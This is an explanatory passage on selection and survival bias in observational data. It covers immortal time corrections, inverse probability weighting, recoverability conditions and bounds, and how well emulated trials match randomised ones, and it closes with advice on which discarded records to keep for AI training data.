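*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish study in which the result depended on the design. Researchers used a patient registry to imitate IDEAL, a trial of when to start dialysis, and found hazard ratios for death of 0.96 to 0.97, consistent with the trial. When they analysed the registry in traditional ways that introduced survival bias, the association reversed.

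### Counting time correctly

If the design leaves some immortal time, a time-dependent analysis, like the one used for the Saskatchewan patients, can still assign it to the right group. A landmark analysis instead compares only the sessions still running at a chosen moment. Both methods require a record of when each review happened.

A later landmark misclassifies fewer sessions but discards more of them. In the example above, a landmark at one hour would treat the 192 sessions reviewed later as unreviewed. A landmark at three hours would classify every session correctly but discard the 488 that had already failed.

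Even with good dates, these methods can give very different results. *Validation of Methods to Control for Immortal Time Bias* (Yang, Kong and colleagues, 2014) tested four of them on the records of 3,928 people with type 2 diabetes in Hong Kong. During follow-up, 1,519 of these people started taking renin-angiotensin inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs, and 39% of these users' follow-up time came before their first dose. The paper compared each result with a pooled analysis of randomised trials, in which the drugs slightly reduced cardiovascular disease.

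| Treatment of the time before the first dose | Adjusted hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as use | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Time-dependent analysis | 1.42 | 1.08 to 1.88 |
| Move it to the non-users | 1.28 | 0.97 to 1.68 |
| Leave it out | 0.89 | 0.68 to 1.17 |
| Randomised trials, for comparison | 0.92 | 0.84 to 1.00 |

The two approaches that Suissa recommends gave ratios above 1, wrongly implying that the drugs cause harm. The raw disease rates suggest why. With immortal time counted as use, users had 1.16 times the disease rate of non-users, and moving that time to the non-users raised the ratio to 2.45. The trials rule out such a large harm, so most of the difference must come from which patients get the drugs. Users already had higher blood pressure and worse kidney function when they joined the registry, and doctors start these drugs when such problems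 get worse.

Correcting for immortal time revealed much of this confounding. The researchers' adjustment probably did not remove all of it, because it used measurements taken when each patient joined. They estimated later values from age and the duration of diabetes, which would miss a sudden decline just before the first prescription.

Leaving out the immortal time gave results closest to those of the trials, but this may be because two errors cancelled out. As with the COPD patients, leaving it out makes the non-users' disease rate too high, which would offset the remaining confounding. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think the pattern of early disease counts against it. Evidence from one class of drugs in one registry is weak support for a method with a known flaw.

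In another comparison, most of the corrections agreed. *Immortal time bias for life-long conditions in retrospective observational studies* (Tyrer, Bhaskaran and Rutherford, 2022) estimated life expectancy for 33,867 people in England with an intellectual disability. The condition is lifelong, but many family doctors recorded it only after policies introduced from 2004 encouraged them to. Anyone whose diagnosis was recorded in 2008 must have been alive in 2003. Counting people as disabled from the day they joined a practice produced an estimate of 65.6 more years of life for ten-year-olds in 2000–2004 but only 58 to 60 in later periods, so life expectancy appeared to have fallen sharply.

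Three corrections removed most of this false decline. One started follow-up at diagnosis, another also matched each person to others who entered at the same time, and a third was time-dependent. Their answers were similar, probably because the comparison group of 980,586 people was so large that moving some extra years into it made little difference. It may also have helped that a doctor can record a lifelong disability without the person's health getting worse, whereas worsening health is a reason to start a blood-pressure drug.

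A fourth correction started follow-up on the date when the doctor had supposedly entered the diagnosis. It failed because practices' software also changed that date when the software was updated or a patient moved. For 623 people, the date fell on or after the day they died or left. People who lived longer had more chances for an update, so the method removed many of their years and made life expectancy look too low. Anyone who keeps a log can avoid this by storing the time of an event separately from the time of the last edit.

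Unfinished attempts also contain information about how long a task takes. An analyst who knows when each person stopped can treat these attempts as censored, as METR could do with its failed attempts. An analyst who also knows why people stopped need not assume that they had the same prospects as those who continued. If half the beginners quit after three hours for reasons unrelated to their progress, each remaining beginner can count as two.

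Records that end for different reasons need to be handled differently. Wang, in *Statistical Methods for Missing Data and Composite Outcomes in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), points out that a patient's record in an intensive-care database stops when the patient is discharged or dies. Treating both as ordinary censoring would group some of the best outcomes with the worst.

### Reweighting the kept records

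Counting one beginner as two is a simple case of inverse probability weighting. Let Y be the quantity of interest, x the recorded facts about a case, and K equal 1 if the record was kept and 0 if not. Let p(x) be the chance that a record with facts x is kept. Then

E[K × Y / p(x)] = E[p(x) × E(Y|x) / p(x)]
= E[E(Y|x)] = E[Y].

The first line holds only if, among records with the same x, being kept is independent of Y. The second line cancels p(x), which is possible only if p(x) is never zero. So the facts that drive selection must be recorded, and every kind of case must have some chance of being kept.

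Suppose a company wants to know how often its programmers test their code before submitting it. The programmers had 600 small tasks and 400 large ones, and the company kept the logs of 90% of the small tasks and 30% of the large ones.

| | All tasks | Tested | Logs kept | Tested, in kept logs | Weight | Weighted tested / total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 600 | 120 | 540 | 108 | 1/0.9 | 120 / 600 |
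| Large | 400 | 280 | 120 | 84 | 1/0.3 | 280 / 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 660 | 192 (29%) | | 400 / 1,000 (40%) |

The weights restore the true 40% but make the estimate less precise, because a few logs now stand for many tasks. Statisticians often measure this loss by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Here the result is about 500, so the 660 logs give about as much precision as 500 equally weighted ones. If the company had kept only 1% of the large tasks, four logs would have to represent 400 tasks.

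The method fails if programmers were also more likely to keep a log when they had tested their code. For the same reason, weighting the simulated chatbot ratings by topic removed only part of their bias. Wang developed a weighting method for cases where the result itself affects whether it is missing, but it needs an instrumental variable, which here means a recorded fact that is related to the result but doesn't directly influence whether the result is missing. Such a fact may be hard to find, and researchers can't confirm from the data that it meets these conditions.

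A log that keeps only successes breaks the other condition, because a failed run has no chance of being kept. In the earlier shortcut example, the log contained 250 successful drives by the shortcut and 450 by the standard route. Someone who knew from another source that the success rates were 50% and 90% could weight the drives by 1/0.5 and 1/0.9. This would bring the weighted total back to 500 drives on each route and remove the false preference for the standard route. But all 1,000 weighted drives would still be successes, so a system trained on them to predict what happens next would learn that shortcuts are safe.

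Keeping even a small random share of failures solves this. If the company saved a random tenth of its 300 failed drives, it would have only 30 extra records, about 25 of them failed shortcuts and five failed standard drives. Counting each saved failure ten times would give roughly the right success rates.

### When the kept data are enough

Bareinboim and colleagues worked out when an analyst can recover facts about all cases from the selected ones. They add a selection node to the causal diagram, with an arrow to it from everything that affects which records are kept. *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022), a neuroscience paper that summarises their work, gives the simplest case. The kept records correctly show how Y depends on X if only X affects selection, but not if Y affects it, whether or not X does too.

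A developer can discard prompts about cooking and still learn how people rate answers to the remaining prompts, but discarding answers because of their ratings biases that estimate. By Berkson's rule, selecting on ratings alone can leave the odds ratio unchanged, but it still distorts the percentages.

The condition for recovering the effect of an action from selected data alone is stricter. *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* (2016) states Bareinboim and Tian's rule that neither the outcome nor anything that influences it other than through the action may influence selection. All three road-safety diagrams examined in the paper break this rule. In two of them the outcome influences selection, and in the third an intermediate variable does.

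Confounding makes selection bias harder to correct because the analyst must deal with both biases at once. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) explains a two-step test in which the analyst tries to rewrite the causal effect in terms of observational probabilities, then checks whether each can be estimated from the selected data. Passing the test is enough to recover the effect, but an effect that fails may still be recoverable another way.

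*Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) considers the case where some quantities can be recovered with the help of unfiltered outside data. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) applies the same idea to experiments and tests it in simulations. Suppose a company runs a randomised trial of an AI tool, and 80% of the volunteers are new employees. The tool saves new employees 20% of their time and experienced ones nothing, so the trial finds an average saving of 16%. If only 30% of the whole staff are new, the average saving across the company would be 6%. The personnel office can supply the share of new employees without recording any more tasks. The calculation is right only if, among people with equal experience, volunteering is unrelated to how much the tool helps.

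### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

When missing outcomes cannot be recovered, an analyst can still calculate the range that must contain the true success rate. Suppose a company knows how 700 of 1,000 conversations turned out, and 490 of them went well. If all 300 unknown ones went badly, the true success rate is 49%, and if they all went well, it is 79%. Calculating this range requires no assumption about why the outcomes are missing, but the range is always as wide as the share that is missing. For the Google assistant, where 0.6% of exchanges had a rating, it would run from almost 0% to almost 100%.

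Sensitivity analysis narrows the range by adding an assumption and varying it. If the company believes that the unknown conversations were at least half as likely to go well as the known ones, but no more likely, the range shrinks to 59.5–70%. Readers who disagree can substitute their own figures.

The same approach works for survival filters, although the bounds can be wide. In Gonçalves and Suzuki's imagined infection trial, investigators may want to know how much the treatment benefits "hardy" patients, who would survive the first three days with or without it. Suppose the treatment never causes an early death. All 50 placebo patients who survive three days are then hardy, and 32 of them die later. Of the 80 treated patients who survive, 50 are hardy, but nobody can tell which. Those 50 could account for anywhere from two to 32 of the later deaths in the treated group, so the benefit could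 be between 0 and 60 percentage points. The true benefit is 20 points, which falls within the bounds even though the assumption is wrong for some patients.

### How well emulated trials match real ones

Medicine offers a rare chance to check these methods because some questions have both a trial and suitable records. The largest coordinated check is RCT-DUPLICATE, funded mainly by the US Food and Drug Administration. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the project's imitations of 32 drug trials using three American insurance databases. The team chose trials that looked feasible to imitate and registered every protocol before comparing outcomes. They compared people starting one drug with people starting another, and adjusted for more than 100 characteristics.

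Wang, Tang and colleagues later reviewed 106 such comparisons from 49 studies, including many from RCT-DUPLICATE. In the table, two results count as agreeing if they differ by less than 1.96 standard errors, which is about the largest difference that chance would usually produce.

| Comparisons | Number | Correlation with the trials | Results that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all | 32 | 0.82 | 75% |
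| RCT-DUPLICATE, closer imitations | 16 | 0.93 | 88% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, the rest | 16 | 0.53 | 69% |
| Review, all | 106 | 0.58 | 79% |
| Review, closer imitations | 62 | 0.83 | 87% |

These figures are encouraging but somewhat overstate the agreement. The RCT-DUPLICATE team defined "closer" after seeing the results. An imprecise study can also count as agreeing with a trial even when their estimates differ widely. For the kidney trial DAPA-CKD, the hazard ratio was 0.61 in the trial and 0.80 in the database, but the two count as agreeing because the database interval ran from 0.52 to 1.26. In cancer research, *Target trial emulation in oncology* applied two other tests: whether the imitation's estimate fell within the trial's confidence interval, and whether both studies supported the same conclusion. Only nine of 21 imitations passed both.

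Three of the RCT-DUPLICATE imitations met none of the project's criteria for agreement. For PARADIGM-HF, a heart-failure trial, the hazard ratio was 0.80 in the trial and 1.02 in the databases. For the COPD trial POET-COPD, it was 0.83 in the trial and 1.02 in the databases. For IMPACT, also a COPD trial, the ratios were 0.85 and 1.13, which were statistically significant in opposite directions. All three trials required patients to stop an existing treatment when they were randomised, which could itself cause a relapse in one group. Doctors seldom stop treatment this way in ordinary practice, so the databases in effect measured something different from the trials.

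Two trials of drugs for acute heart disease were imitated using insurance records, but the imitations left out everyone who had died in hospital. Patients start these drugs in hospital, while the records show only prescriptions filled after discharge. The imitations estimated smaller benefits than the trials did, with hazard ratios of 0.88 instead of 0.81 for TRITON-TIMI and 0.92 instead of 0.84 for PLATO. Better time alignment can't correct this selection without hospital drug records.

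Confounding probably explains another failure. SAVOR-TIMI compared an expensive new diabetes drug with a placebo and found no difference in heart disease (a hazard ratio of 1.00). The databases contain no placebo, so the database study compared the new drug with an older, cheaper one and got a hazard ratio of 0.81. Patients on the newer drug may have been wealthier, and insurance claims record wealth poorly.

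Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, traced most of the disagreement in 29 of these pairs to three features: starting treatment in hospital, stopping an old treatment at randomisation, and delayed drug effects. Once the model included these features, almost no variation remained beyond chance. But they had chosen that model from 1,024 candidates using only 29 results. In the broader review, a similar model explained only about 10% of the variation.

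Predictions made before a trial's results are released are harder to adjust, even unconsciously, towards those results. Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) includes seven such predictions, and trial results are now available for six of them.

| Trial | Trial result | Prediction from records |
|---|---|---|
| CAROLINA | 0.98 | 0.91 |
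| PRONOUNCE | 1.28 | 1.35 |
| SEPRA | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| SOUL | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| GRADE | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| COBRRA-VTE | 0.44 | 0.67 |

The first four predictions were close, although PRONOUNCE ended early and its interval, from 0.59 to 2.79, would have included almost any prediction. The results of GRADE and COBRRA-VTE differed from the predictions by more than chance would usually explain. The researchers had classed the imitation of COBRRA-VTE as close in design, so closely matching a trial's design does not guarantee the same results.

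The project's researchers propose using such gaps to test later studies. They first imitate a finished trial using the records and measure how far the estimate is from the trial's result. They then use the same records to study a related question and check whether the conclusion would still hold if the estimate had a similar error. For example, the estimate from the databases for RECORD1, a trial of a blood thinner after hip replacement, was 0.17, while the trial's result was 0.25. A study of the same drug after knee replacement should therefore allow for an estimate that is about a third too low. The full method also scales the gap by the precision of each study. It assumes that the error carries over from one question to the next, an assumption the researchers describe as untestable.

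### What to keep, and what it costs

| How records go missing | Remedy | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| A label goes only to people or sessions that lasted (survival filter) | Sequential trials or time-dependent analysis | Start times, time of the labelled event, and condition just before it |
| People enter the data only after lasting for some time (survival filter) | Start at time zero, or calculate bounds | Records, or at least a count, of those who left earlier |
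| Unfinished attempts are dropped (completion filter) | Treat them as censored | When and why each person stopped |
| Failures are deleted (outcome filter) | Keep the discards or a random share of them | Failed runs and the share kept |
| Dangerous outcomes are too rare to appear | Add examples from elsewhere, such as accident videos | Outside examples and the true frequency of such outcomes |
| Most users don't rate answers | Ask a random sample, then weight the replies | A high response rate and facts about those who don't reply |
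| Split votes between annotators are removed | Train on all votes | Each annotator's vote |
| Test questions are chosen by how models did | Audit a random sample of all candidates | Rejected questions as well as accepted ones |

Setting aside a random sample before applying any filter helps with nearly every row. Comparing the sample with the kept data measures the filter's effects directly, including effects nobody thought to look for. But this works poorly for rare events. A 1% sample of the 735,000 harsh driving events in VZCrash would contain one or two of the 143 confirmed crashes. For such data, it's better to keep every known rare event and a random share of everything else, and to record the share.

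Privacy is the most serious problem with keeping discarded records, which can be more sensitive than kept ones because they include crashes, abandoned personal conversations and the work of people who quit. Some of those people may have asked the company to delete their data. For weighting, a developer often needs only a short entry for each discarded record, giving its time, task type and reason for removal, and can delete the content. A system can't learn what a failure looks like from these entries, so someone still has to decide whether that knowledge justifies keeping the full record.

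Storing discarded data is a problem mostly for video, and keeping only a random sample reduces the space needed. Many discards come from broken equipment or careless annotators and would add noise to the training data, and a system that imitated failed runs would learn to fail. But a developer does not have to train on everything it keeps. It can train the imitating system on filtered data and use the failures to train the part that predicts the outcomes of actions. The random sample can be kept out of training and used only to check the results.
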